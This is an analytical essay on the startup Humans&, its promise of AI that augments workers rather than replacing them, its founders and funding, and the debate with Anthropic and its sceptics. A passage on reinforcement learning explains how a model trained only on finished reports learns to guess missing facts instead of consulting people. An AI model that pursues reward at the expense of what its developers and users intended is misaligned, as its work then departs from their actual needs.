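# Humans&amp; and its pitch to augment workers rather than replace them

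## What Humans&amp; is, and what it means to augment or replace a worker

Humans&amp; (pronounced "humans and") is an AI company in San Francisco. Like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, it trains its own models, but it promises models that help people work together instead of doing their jobs for them. The company began in late 2025 and announced itself on 20 January 2026, when it had about 20 staff, no product and $480 million from investors. *New AI Startup Humans&amp; Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026) describes the goal as strengthening what people contribute at work rather than replacing it. Co-founder Andi Peng told The New York Times that Anthropic, her former employer, trains its model to work autonomously, whereas she sees machines and humans as complementary.

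### The founders

Most accounts of the launch, including eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*, present five people as founders.

Peng came from Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in its profile *Andi Peng* that she led Anthropic's national security safety evaluations while she was a doctoral student at MIT. Such evaluations typically check whether a model could help someone do serious damage, for instance with weapons. Her research dealt with how robots and other learning systems can pick up what people prefer.

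Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where they worked on the Grok chatbot. Before that, Zelikman was at Stanford, where CoCoLab, a research group on computation and cognition, lists him among its people. Noah Goodman, the Stanford professor who runs the group, is the fourth founder. Other members say they are interested in how language lets people work together, or in building machines that learn from and communicate with others. Those interests are close to the company's pitch, so at least part of the idea seems to predate the funding round.

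The fifth is Georges Harik, who was Google's seventh employee and helped build its first advertising systems. He is also one of the two lead investors.

Sources differ on who founded the company. *Humans&amp;*, a page by the early investor Scale Venture Partners, lists the same five names. But in a post for the same firm, *Announcing our investment in humans&amp;*, Ramakrishnan (2026) credits only Zelikman and Harik. Another investor, Forerunner, lists Zelikman, Goodman and Peng on its page *humans&amp;*, and the business site Founded lists four founders, with Goodman as an adviser. Zelikman is the only person on every list. The differences are most likely due to timing. Scale first invested in October 2025, before the company had found an office, and the others may have joined or received the title a little later. A university professor might also have a looser role than the rest.

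Chowdhry (2026), in *Humans&amp; Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation*, lists Google, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Meta as previous employers of the founding researchers. Some staff came from universities. In *On joining humans&amp;* (2026), an early employee recalls leaning towards an academic career until he heard the pitch. He says he joined for "the mission", the small team and the chance to continue his PhD work. People who have just taken a job tend to speak well of it, so this is weak evidence about what the company will do, but it does suggest that some of the staff took the promise seriously when they signed up. These sources describe the team around the launch, so they don't show who works there in December 2026.

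### The money

A seed round is a company's first large sale of shares to investors, usually before it has a product. Most are a tiny fraction of the size of this one, which Chowdhry ranks among the largest in the AI industry. SV Angel, a venture capital firm that backs young companies, led it with Harik. The other investors included the chipmaker Nvidia, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Alphabet's venture arm GV. Bellan (2026) reported in *Humans&amp;, a ‘human-centric’ AI startup founded by Anthropic, xAI, Google alums* that Laurene Powell Jobs's firm Emerson Collective also invested.

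The investors paid $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion, a price that some commentators found hard to credit. How much of the company they got for it depends on whether the valuation includes the new money:

- If it does, the company was worth $4.0 billion before the round, and the investors bought 480/4,480, or about 10.7%.
- If it does not, the company was worth $4.96 billion afterwards, and they bought 480/4,960, or about 9.7%.

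The first reading looks more likely. $4.48 billion is an odd figure for anyone to settle on, but it is exactly what one gets by adding $480 million to a round $4 billion. The company's law firm gives slightly different numbers that fit the same pattern. Goodwin (2026) puts the round at "over $500 million" and the valuation at approximately $4.5 billion, which again leaves about $4 billion for the company before the new money, and makes the share sold a little over 11%. Goodwin's page dates from March, so late investors may have topped up the January sum. It is also possible that the lawyers counted earlier cheques, such as Scale's from October. (The $4.8 billion in Bowden's headline appears to be a slip, since the article beneath it has $4.48 billion.)

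The $4.48 billion valuation calls for caution for two reasons. Investors bought only about a tenth of the company, and the valuation applies the price of that tenth to the whole. Also, a lead investor normally negotiates the price that the others accept, and Harik was both a founder selling shares and a lead investor buying them. This is less worrying because SV Angel was the other lead.

The list of backers is also weak evidence about whether augmenting workers is the better business. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every large AI lab. GV's parent company, Alphabet, develops the Gemini models and owns part of Anthropic. Investors like these can do well whichever approach wins, and a stake in Humans&amp; may be just a hedge.

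### One job, five tasks

*Automation* means using a machine to do a task that a person did before. *Augmentation* means using a machine to make a person better at work they still do. An AI product can do both, because a job consists of many tasks, and a machine can take over one of them while helping the person with the rest.

Take a claims adjuster, the person an insurer sends to look at a flooded house. Suppose that a claim takes ten hours, and that the insurer then buys a tool that turns the adjuster's notes and photographs into a finished report. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

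| Task | Hours before | Hours with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the house and measure the damage | 3 | 3 |
| Price the repairs | 2 | 2 |
| Read the policy and decide what it covers | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Write the report | 2.5 | 0.5 (checking it) |
| Agree a settlement with the homeowner | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

The tool has automated report writing and augmented the adjuster, who used to handle four claims in a 40-hour week and now handles five. So asking whether the tool automates or augments makes little sense without specifying the task or person.

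Now suppose a second insurer buys the same tool but employs clerks who only write up the adjusters' notes. Its adjusters are no worse off, but the clerks lose their only task, and with it their jobs. The outcomes differ because the two insurers had divided the work differently beforehand, and the company that sold the tool had no say in that.

Even at the first insurer, the adjusters may not all keep their jobs. If it has 100 of them and 400 claims a week, 80 could now do the work. The other 20 would then lose their jobs, even though those who stay are better at the work than before. To keep all 100 busy, the insurer would need 500 claims a week, a rise of 25%. Faster reports don't lead to more claims, though the insurer might start to visit small claims that it used to settle by telephone. In other trades, a lower cost brings in many new customers, and employment can hold steady or even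 grow.

An employer *replaces* a worker when machines have taken over enough tasks that it no longer needs the person. A developer can make this easier or harder, but can't honestly promise that workers won't be replaced, because its customers make that decision.

### Complements

Economists have a more exact test of whether a tool is good for workers. Labour and a tool are *complements* if having more of one makes the other more valuable. If output is F(L, K), where L is the amount of labour and K the amount of the tool, this means ∂²F/∂L∂K > 0, so an extra hour of labour adds more to output when there is more of the tool. For *substitutes* the sign is negative. The tool can stand in for the worker, and an extra hour of labour is worth less the more of the tool an employer has.

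If a settled claim is worth $800 to the insurer, leaving aside the cost of the tool, then a tool that cuts the time per claim from ten hours to eight raises what an hour of the adjuster's time brings in from $80 to $100. A tool for writing up notes is also worthless until somebody visits the house and takes some, so in this case the adjuster and the tool are complements.

They may not stay that way. Suppose the insurer adds a drone that measures the damage, and then models that price the repairs, read the policy and write a report that needs no checking. The adjuster now only has the one-hour talk with the homeowner left to do, and that hour brings in $800, so by this measure the adjuster is more valuable than ever. But 400 claims a week now take only 400 hours, which is work for ten people. The 90 who lost their jobs would want one of those ten, so there is no reason to expect wages to rise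 tenfold. If a machine then learns to handle the talk too, the adjuster's hour will be worth nothing.

This is an extreme case, and real jobs rarely break up so neatly. But it matters for the Humans&amp; pitch because the machines made the remaining human work more productive at every step except the last. A firm selling the machines for any of those earlier steps could truthfully describe them as augmentation.

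### Agents and reinforcement learning

Two technical terms explain why the company thinks that the way a lab trains its models affects which of these outcomes people get.

An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, while a plain chatbot only answers questions. A chatbot asked about a flood claim might draft a paragraph for the adjuster to paste into the report. An agent could open the claim file, find the policy, email a builder for a quote, then write and send the report. With a chatbot, the adjuster still decides what to do next and carries results from one task to another. An agent can do this too, which makes replacement a more immediate question than it was with chatbots.

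In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A grader, which may be a person, a computer program or another model, gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely, and the process repeats. Zelikman and Goodman had worked on a closely related method at Stanford, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in 2022. A language model wrote out its reasoning on a set of problems, and the researchers trained it further on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, over several rounds.

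No one has to show the model how to do the task, but it learns whatever earns reward, even if that isn't what its developers wanted.

A lab might train a model to write flood reports by rewarding each report that a grader finds complete. In one case, the adjuster hasn't noted whether the water came from a river or a burst pipe, and the policy may cover only one of the two. A good colleague would ask. But if nobody is there to answer during training, asking earns no reward, and the model will do better by making a plausible guess. Many rounds of this would tend to produce a model that works alone and seldom consults anyone, even if no one at the lab intended to cut the adjuster out.

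Humans&amp; proposes to change what the training rewards. Scale Venture Partners, an investor, contrasts "single-turn task completion", in which a model finishes a job in one reply, with training models to pursue goals over a long period alongside people. Such a model would propose plans, negotiate trade-offs, remember what happened earlier and help users clarify what they want. However, the investor calls the company's AI "not just" a tool for automation, which leaves open the possibility that it will automate a lot of work.

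Rewarding a model for a person's success over several weeks is a sound idea, because it would encourage the model to ask about the burst pipe, but it is much harder to do. When the reward arrives only after hundreds of exchanges, it is hard to tell which of them earned it and so which behaviour to strengthen. The training also needs someone on the other side of the conversation, for far more hours than any company could pay people to do it. One way round this is to train a second model to play the person, and Humans&amp; later built one.

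## The New York Times interview: Andi Peng's case against the AI labs

Peng made her case in an interview with Cade Metz, who covers technology for The New York Times. His article, *An A.I. Start-Up Says It Wants to Empower Workers, Not Replace Them*, came out on 20 January 2026, the day of the launch. It opens with Peng's old job on an Anthropic team that tried to stop the company's models from lying or harming users' mental health. She came to see a larger problem, which was that Anthropic, like many of its competitors, was trying to build technology that would "systematically replace people in the workforce". Telecom Live's *An AI startup says it wants to empower workers, not replace them* reprints this passage.

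That is Metz's paraphrase, so it is hard to know whether Peng would defend the word "systematically". Her own remarks are narrower. She said that Anthropic trains its model to work autonomously, and she objected to the company's pride in models that run for hours without help. She saw the industry's interest in long unaided tasks as an interest in replacing workers with machines. By contrast, she said, "I think of machines and humans as complementary."

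Peng was well placed to know what Anthropic trained for, because she had worked there on reinforcement learning and post-training as well as safety. Post-training is the stage at which a lab shapes the behavior of a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. She had less basis for saying what would happen to workers, since that depends on many employers, and by January she also had a competing product to promote.

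Peng seems to have used "complementary" in the everyday sense, that people and machines are good at different things and do better together. That can be true of a team even when the employer needs fewer people on it. Her complaint about Anthropic implies that a lab can also build a machine that substitutes for people, so her remark makes most sense as a design goal rather than a fixed fact about machines.

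### Harik on teams, and the product as first described

Harik started from how people work. "No one really accomplishes anything alone," he told the newspaper, adding that it is mostly teams that build amazing things. He also said that many of the company's investors are human and "care where humanity is going". (This may well be true of the individuals. Nvidia and GV are another matter.)

He and the others had in mind something like an instant messaging service in which an AI would join group conversations among colleagues, friends or members of a community. It could do research, ask questions when a request was unclear, and remember what it learned from one week to the next. The founders argued that existing chatbots do not behave this way because labs optimise them to answer prompts. They planned to use long-horizon reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on what happens many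 steps later, and a multi-agent version, in which several participants act in the same exercise.

Harik's premise is hard to dispute, since a chatbot that talks to one person at a time misses most of what goes on in a team. But software for teams can replace workers too, because coordination is also a job. Someone at an insurance company may spend the week booking visits and chasing adjusters for missing photographs, and an AI that remembers what everybody agreed could take over much of that. Something similar has happened at Anthropic. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes an administrative assistant there who built an agent to manage calendars and sort email, and says that the company kept its clerical staff lean while it grew quickly.

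### The argument in four steps

Peng gave an interview and not a proof, but her position seems to need four claims:

1. The labs train their models to work for long stretches without help.
2. A model turns into whatever its training rewards.
3. A model that works without help substitutes for workers.
4. A model trained to collaborate would make workers more valuable instead.

Good evidence supports claim 1, at least at Anthropic. Claim 2 is sound but leaves out the product a lab builds around the model. The evidence on claim 3 is mixed. Claim 4 was Peng's judgement, since nobody had tested it by January 2026.

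### Training for unaided work

Anthropic is open about wanting models that work alone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the week after Peng's interview, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the "powerful AI" he expects. People could give it tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it would do them on its own "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary".

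The company's publicity also fits Peng's complaint. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, which measures what AI models can do, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR counts the hours a skilled person would need for the task, so the measure is an amount of human labour. Anthropic (2026) also advertises a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on which Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days.

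These documents show what Anthropic measures and is proud of, which is not quite the same as what it rewards in training. It would be odd, though, for a lab to keep improving on a measure that its training ignored, and Peng had seen the training herself. Her claim about other companies is weaker because she had no comparable inside knowledge of them.

### The same model in two products

Rewarding only finished tasks may well produce a model that seldom consults anyone, but it does not determine how people use the model. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, compared how people produced a blog post or article in different products (Anthropic, 2026). Across the ordinary chat window and Cowork, an agent for office tasks, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, an agent made mainly for writing software,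 the median session had a single prompt from the person.

Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. The use of stronger models in Claude Code could explain part of that gap, but it was still 0.26 points among sessions that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

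That conclusion may be too strong, because people who want to hand over a whole task tend to open Claude Code. Still, a person who wants to can work through 13 drafts with a model from the lab Peng criticises. This counts against the idea that collaboration requires a new kind of training, and it slightly favours Harik's emphasis on the product.

### If a person still sets and checks the task

A model that works alone for eight hours has not necessarily replaced anyone, because a person still has to choose the task and judge the result. If a task takes a person T hours, but only c hours to set up for a model and check afterward, the same staff can complete T/c times as many tasks.

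If T is eight hours and c is one, each person can handle eight times as much work. Unless the employer finds more work for its staff, seven out of eight may lose their jobs, even though a human is in charge of every task. So the presence of a supervisor does not answer Peng's argument. Whether longer tasks reduce staffing further depends on how c changes as T grows. If a 40-hour task takes five hours to set and check, the ratio of T to c is still eight. If it still takes one hour, the ratio is 40.

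*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from inside an AI lab. It found that by August 2026, agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour the employees worked themselves. Checking the agents' work still took a lot of time, and even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and employees were spending time on "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of the agents.

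In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) notes that the agents spent more time waiting for people than working. He relates this to cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of safety science in the early 1980s, as computers took over control of dangerous equipment. Its central idea is that automation changes the work people do rather than simply reducing it. On this view, Peng is too quick to conclude that AI working "unaided" means people are "replaced".

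That holds for the people who already have the jobs, but Anthropic was also hiring differently. According to 华尔街见闻, junior posts fell from 27% of its technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and in an April survey about a third of its machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The company tripled in size over the past year, so the number of junior hires may not have fallen even though their share did.

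Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, says in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company hires more people with long experience than it used to because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher once needed a large team to run experiments, but Claude now runs them. Claude complements the senior researcher and replaces the team, so the same model fits both sides of Peng's contrast between machines that complement people and machines that replace them.

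Most of this had not yet happened when Peng was at Anthropic. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They were getting a lot more done, but some worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. Most could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, according to notes on the survey, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Her criticism was therefore more a forecast than a description of Anthropic when she worked there, and it has held up fairly well for junior staff.

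But Anthropic is an unusual employer. Its engineers' code output per head grew fivefold in six months, and it still had enough work to hire more of them. Few insurers would have that much extra work. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists held 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring. The interviews are imperfect evidence because customers may be reluctant to tell a supplier about layoffs, but they did mention hiring freezes, which are also awkward to admit.

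### Anthropic's side

Anthropic does not appear to have answered Peng directly, but it has said a lot about jobs before and since her interview, and much of it supports her case.

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Fortune, 2026). He urged companies and politicians to stop "sugarcoating" the risk. That June, Fortune (2025) reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had also warned of a possible "pretty terrible decade" in which people have lost their jobs but AI has not yet produced the advances in biology that could improve their lives. In his January essay, Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that will displace work from the lower skill levels upwards.

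In *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn't coming for jobs*, Kahn (2026) found few executives at the World Economic Forum who agreed with Amodei's timing. Kahn points out that Amodei had also expected AI to write up to 90% of code by the end of 2025. That seems to have come true at Anthropic, but the share at other software companies was 25–40%, so Amodei may judge the rest of the economy too much by his own firm.

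Peng and Amodei largely agree about what very capable models could do to workers, but they disagree about whether it is avoidable. Amodei writes as though capable AI will replace workers no matter who builds it, so the sensible response is to warn people and prepare. Peng attributes the replacement to what the labs have chosen to train. If Amodei is right, a company that trains for collaboration will not save many jobs, because employers who want a substitute can buy one from somebody else. Amodei's own company could do something about the harm he warns of if Peng is right.

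This also bears on the charge that Anthropic was *trying* to replace people. Anthropic is working towards Amodei's picture of success, which is a system that does whole jobs like an employee. A company can expect its technology to eliminate jobs without aiming for that, and can regret the losses, but the distinction makes little difference to the people who lose their jobs.

Other statements from Anthropic are much more hopeful. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, spoke to Axios five days before Peng's interview appeared. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), he said that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people bring to it, so "human oversight, direction and iteration" are more valuable there. His argument is very close to Peng's thesis, but it rests on a weakness in the models that Anthropic is trying to remove.

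Amodei sounded milder in May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%, which expands to fill the working day, and people become ten times as productive. This is the T/c calculation with a ratio of ten. Everyone stays employed only if there is ten times as much work to do, or if people find new work elsewhere. Fortune reports that he had returned to stronger warnings by June.

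Anthropic's economists have tried to put the two outlooks into one model in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which covers the United States in 2030. If AI raises growth to no more than about twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only if growth is faster than anything on record, in which case society as a whole is far richer. Amodei's forecast belongs with the model's extreme cases, so Anthropic can hold both positions only if it is unsure which scenario will happen.

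### What the Economic Index measures

The Index seems to test Peng's charge directly, because it reports how much use of Claude is automation and how much is augmentation.

| Sample, Claude.ai | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 57% | 43% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% |

The 2025 starting figures appeared in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), which summarizes the March 2026 edition, gives the later figures and adds that automation had the larger share only once, in August 2025. By these figures, people work with Claude a little more often than they delegate tasks to it, and automation's share has not risen steadily.

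To get such figures, Anthropic draws a sample of conversations, a million of them for February 2026. As Anthropic (2026) explains in the January edition, it then has Claude answer set questions about the anonymised transcripts. Each conversation goes into one of five types. Two count as automation:

- *Directive*: the person hands over the task, as in "translate this document".
- *Feedback loop*: the person adds a little direction along the way, as in "edit this email" and then "make it more casual".

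The other three count as augmentation. In *task iteration*, the person and Claude develop something together over several rounds. In *validation*, Claude checks the person's own work, and in *learning*, Claude explains something. A feedback loop differs only slightly from task iteration, and Clark called the distinctions "subtle" when the Index began.

The figures say less about Peng's charge than they seem to. They cover Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, and leave out Claude Code, whose traffic Anthropic counts with its API, the interface through which other software uses Claude. Coding has been moving from the one to the other, and the most autonomous work has gone with it. In the June edition, Anthropic itself concedes that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI". (Automation fell sharply in the API data too between November and February. But PPC Land,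 a marketing news site, puts that down to a shift in how workflows are classified, and Claude Code splits one job into many small calls, each of which gets its own label.)

The augmentation share also includes conversations that have nothing to do with jobs, such as asking Claude to explain the offside rule. By February, 42% of conversations were personal and 12% were for coursework, leaving 46% for work. Each conversation counts once, whether it saved the user two minutes or two weeks.

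The most serious problem is that the Index classifies what people type, while Peng was talking about what happens to workers. The Index would classify the adjuster's report-writing tool as automation, even though the adjuster keeps the job. It would count a manager's 13 rounds with Claude on a report as augmentation, even if a junior analyst would otherwise have written the report. Most use could therefore be classified as augmentation while AI replaces many workers, or as automation while it replaces few.

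### Whom the model asks

In January 2026, Humans& had no model that could show whether training for collaboration is better for workers. Anthropic's data provide some indirect evidence, but it is mixed.

In the March edition, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were more likely to work back and forth with Claude and less likely to hand tasks over. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about five percentage points, or four after Anthropic adjusted for the task, the model, the country and the type of use. This suggests that people settle on collaboration once they know the tool, as Peng would expect. But Claude itself judged whether the conversations succeeded, and people who got little out of it had presumably stopped using it before Anthropic made the comparison.

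In the June edition's survey of about 9,700 users, the people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work. They were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. They may simply be enthusiasts, and they may be wrong about their prospects. Respondents in general worried much less about themselves than about others. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. When Anthropic asked what they hoped for from an AI economy, over half described meaningful work alongside AI or new opportunities, and just over half wanted AI to automate the tedious parts of their jobs, so a product that only collaborated would disappoint many of them.

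A more basic difficulty with the fourth claim is that the same abilities could also help a model replace workers. When the flood report doesn't give the cause of the flood, Humans& wants the model to ask. Asking the adjuster would keep the adjuster involved, but the model could ask the homeowner instead. It would then need the adjuster less than a model that could only guess, because it could gather the missing facts itself. Amodei includes asking for clarification in his description of the powerful AI he expects to do an employee's work. Similarly, a model that remembers how a team works is more useful to the team, but it is also better prepared to do a member's job when that person leaves.

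So the habits that Humans& hopes to train would be equally useful in an assistant and a replacement. To favour the assistant, the reward would have to depend on the effect on the worker as well as the quality of the work, for example on whether the adjuster judges the next claim better. Long-horizon training makes this possible because the reward can be given after the next claim. But a lab would still have to choose such a reward, and a customer who pays per settled claim would have little reason to ask for it.

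## Futurism and other sceptics

A customer who pays per settled claim has little reason to care what happens to the adjuster, and several writers doubted from the start that Humans& would have much reason to care either. In January 2026, Landymore responded to the Times interview with *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood*, published on the technology news site Futurism. His headline compares the company to the wolf in the story, which acts friendly towards the girl it intends to eat.

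### What Futurism argued

Much of the article is mockery. Landymore calls the founders "cast-offs" of "ethically dubious" companies, and describes Nvidia, Bezos and Google Ventures as "moral paragons of human empowerment all". He reminds readers that Grok, which two of the founders helped build, had earned the nickname "MechaHitler". He says very little about the product beyond quoting its description as an "AI version of an instant messaging app".

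Beneath the jokes, Landymore makes an argument about incentives. AI executives admit that their technology may put people out of work, and some of their customers boast about replacing staff. This gives entrepreneurs an opening to "peddle a more humane message", which they may do "in good faith or not in good faith, naively or cynically". Landymore argues that the message would sell whether or not the founders meant it. He does not accuse them of lying, whatever the headline implies.

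The sceptics have a good point, and a rough calculation shows how much it should affect a reader's view of the company. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the company is sincere. A sincere company would certainly say that it wants to help workers. An insincere one might say so 80% of the time, since the message pleases journalists and recruits. Hearing it multiplies the odds of sincerity by 1/0.8, or 1.25, which raises the probability from 50% to about 56%. The reader has learned almost nothing from the slogan, but has no reason to be more suspicious either.

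The article is less careful with details. Landymore writes that Amodei predicted AI "would replace over half" of entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei said it "could" replace half, a figure that an opinion piece, The Salt Lake Tribune's *A ‘white-collar blood bath’ doesn’t have to be our fate* (2025), reported correctly. "Cast-offs" suggests that the labs got rid of these people, yet by the article's own account Peng fell out with Anthropic over its aims. The article also leaves out Harik and Goodman, and the term hardly fits Goodman, a Stanford professor.

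The article also cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a leader who expects whole categories of work to disappear. According to Newport's *Why Isn’t AI Taking Our Jobs*, Altman later said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a "jobs apocalypse". This barely weakens the argument, which depends only on the public being worried about jobs, and that worry can persist after an executive changes his mind.

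Oddly, the article ends with a quotation that favours the company's approach. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had told the Times that designers were turning to "human-centered approaches", which he traced to "the fundamental principle of ensuring human control". Shneiderman has argued for such designs for years, so his view carries some weight. But human control does not protect jobs, because one person can control machines that do the work of many.

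### The launch post and the $24 million

The satirical site SiliconSnark pointed out in *Humans&, Human-Centric AI, and the Art of Not Mentioning a $480M Seed* (2026) that the company left its seed funding out of its LinkedIn introduction, which talked about trust, relationships and "deeper connective tissue". The site suggests that Humans& may have wanted people to see a serious research lab rather than another overexcited startup. Its less charitable explanation is that the sum invites awkward questions, such as whether a messaging app needs half a billion dollars on its first day.

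The satirist concedes that the company did not lie. It did not hide much either, since Harik discussed his investors with The New York Times for an article that appeared the same day. Like most companies' launch posts, the post shows how Humans& wants to look.

SiliconSnark also calculated that the company had "roughly $24 million per employee". This is correct for the $480 million raised and a staff of about 20, but the preceding sentence is about the valuation, so a reader could easily think the figure refers to that. The valuation comes to $224 million per employee. If the round reached "over $500 million", as Goodwin says, the company raised at least $25 million per employee.

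Dividing the round by the number of staff makes it look sillier than it was. A lab that trains its own models needs a lot of computing power, and Humans& was raising money for the people it would hire as well as the 20 it had. Researchers are also very expensive. In *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*, Low (2026) reprints a Wall Street Journal article in which Kate Clark reports that chief executives of the largest technology companies were offering more than $300 million to hire AI experts. Compared with those offers, $24 million per employee is not obviously extravagant.

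### Outlets that repeated the pitch

Other publications did not share these doubts. eWeek opened by saying that much of the AI sector focuses on replacing human labour, while one startup "is centering its technology on people instead". The reporter stated the company's own account of itself as present fact, when there was no technology for anyone to examine.

*A New Titan in the Arena* (2026) announces that the round "redefines the economics of early-stage venture capital", and gives the valuation as $4.8 billion in both the headline and the text. Bowden's headline had the same wrong figure, so one writer may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third. PYMNTS's *AI Startups Hit Unicorn Status at Seed Stage* uses Humans& as its "case in point" for a funding boom with no sign of slowing. (A unicorn is a private company worth at least $1 billion.)

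A reporter who had compared the company's statements would have found it hard to see how the big labs can be both stuck on short answers and too keen on 50-hour runs. Zelikman complained to the Times about "questioning and answering", and Ramakrishnan, the investor at Scale, says that the big labs optimise for finishing a task in a single turn. But Peng complained that Anthropic was proud of models that ran for "eight hours, 24 hours, 50 hours".

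Zelikman's and Peng's complaints can be reconciled, since in both cases the person makes a request and then has nothing to do until the result arrives. But addressing Zelikman's would require models that pursue goals over a longer period, while addressing Peng's would require models that involve people more often along the way. A lab that achieved only the first would have built the kind of machine Peng left Anthropic to avoid. None of the sceptics raised this problem, although it is a better objection to the idea itself than anything about Grok.

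### Motive

The sceptics' objections concern the company's motives, its founders' record, its lack of a product and its price. Whether they matter depends on whether the reader is assessing Humans&'s thesis that training models to collaborate will make workers more valuable, or its promise to build such models and keep doing so when something else would pay better.

Doubts about the company's motives are a reason to question its promise but not its thesis, which could be true even if a cynic stated it to raise money. People who rely on the promise have good reason to ask what would hold the company to it.

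To answer the sceptics convincingly, Humans& would have to do something that an insincere company would be unwilling to do. It could charge for each person who uses the product. If an insurer with 100 adjusters then laid off 20, Humans& would lose a fifth of its revenue from that insurer, whereas it would lose nothing if it charged per settled claim. Humans& could also turn away customers who want to cut staff, or publish figures on whether its users keep their jobs. A commitment in the company's charter would help less, because Peng's complaint was about Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose directors must already weigh the public interest alongside profit.

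Nobody at Humans& seems to have replied to Landymore, so the nearest thing to a reply is what its people and backers said at the launch. Harik's assurance that many of the investors care about humanity is another statement that commits nobody to anything. Ramakrishnan gives three reasons for investing: the founders' research credentials, their experience of shipping models, and their "conviction to pursue a fundamentally different vision for AI". The last is relevant, but he doesn't discuss what happens when a customer asks for the same software in order to employ fewer people.

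The investors in Humans& tell us little about whether its pitch is sincere. Dominguez notes in *Sierra Hits a $30B Valuation, Nvidia Backs 48 AI Neolabs* (2026) that Nvidia has backed 48 "neolabs", startups that put long-term research ahead of products. Nvidia can't have chosen each one for its views on labour, so its investment in Humans& isn't evidence either way.

Some investors also worry about founders' motives, though for their own reasons. In the report that Low reprints, Dave Munichiello, a managing partner at GV, asks whether AI founders in general mean to stay for a decade or simply have "four houses" to pay for. GV owns part of Humans&, but Munichiello was speaking as a backer of another lab, Flapping Airplanes. The worry arose because Thinking Machines, the lab of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost three founders to OpenAI and Meta within a few months. Humans&'s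 promise to augment workers rests on the convictions of its five founders, so it also depends on their reasons to stay.

### The founders' record

Judging people by their former employers is a poor method, particularly when they left over a disagreement. Landymore also brings up the thousands of nonconsensual sexual images that Grok generated in January 2026, but Zelikman had presumably left xAI by the previous October, when Scale had invested in his new company.

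A fairer version of the objection is that at least two of the founders helped build the kind of system that their company now presents as the wrong approach. Ramakrishnan, one of the investors, praises Zelikman for "developing the agent RL recipe for Grok 4", the reinforcement learning that taught the model to act as an agent. Peng criticizes Anthropic for similar work, and she worked on reinforcement learning there herself.

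Calling this hypocrisy would be harsh. People change their minds, and those who have trained agents should know better than most how to train them differently. But the founders could use the same skills to build what they describe or the opposite, so their past jobs have no bearing on the thesis. Only a record at Humans& could answer this objection, and the company was three months old in January.

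### The missing product

Humans& had no product in January, so nobody could check its thesis, but this was not evidence against the thesis. The company addressed the lack of a product by releasing models from September 2026 on.

Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital says in the report reprinted by Low that the "vast majority" of neolabs will end up with something only slightly better than what exists. He adds, "And if you’re incrementally better than alternatives, you don’t matter." This is probably too strong, since plenty of companies live on small advantages, but Humans&'s $4.48 billion valuation would be hard to justify with one.

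*The $480M Bet On Collaborative AI*, a largely favourable March 2026 newsletter from Roko's Basilisk, raises the question of why businesses would adopt a startup's platform when Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and Slack are adding AI agents to tools businesses already pay for. It cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of the year.

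According to the newsletter, the company answers that a model trained from the start to coordinate people is fundamentally different from a general model with a memory feature added. A fair test would compare the two with the same teams, and give the general model the same memory and group chat. If the general model did as well, Humans& would have designed a nice product, but the special training would be unnecessary.

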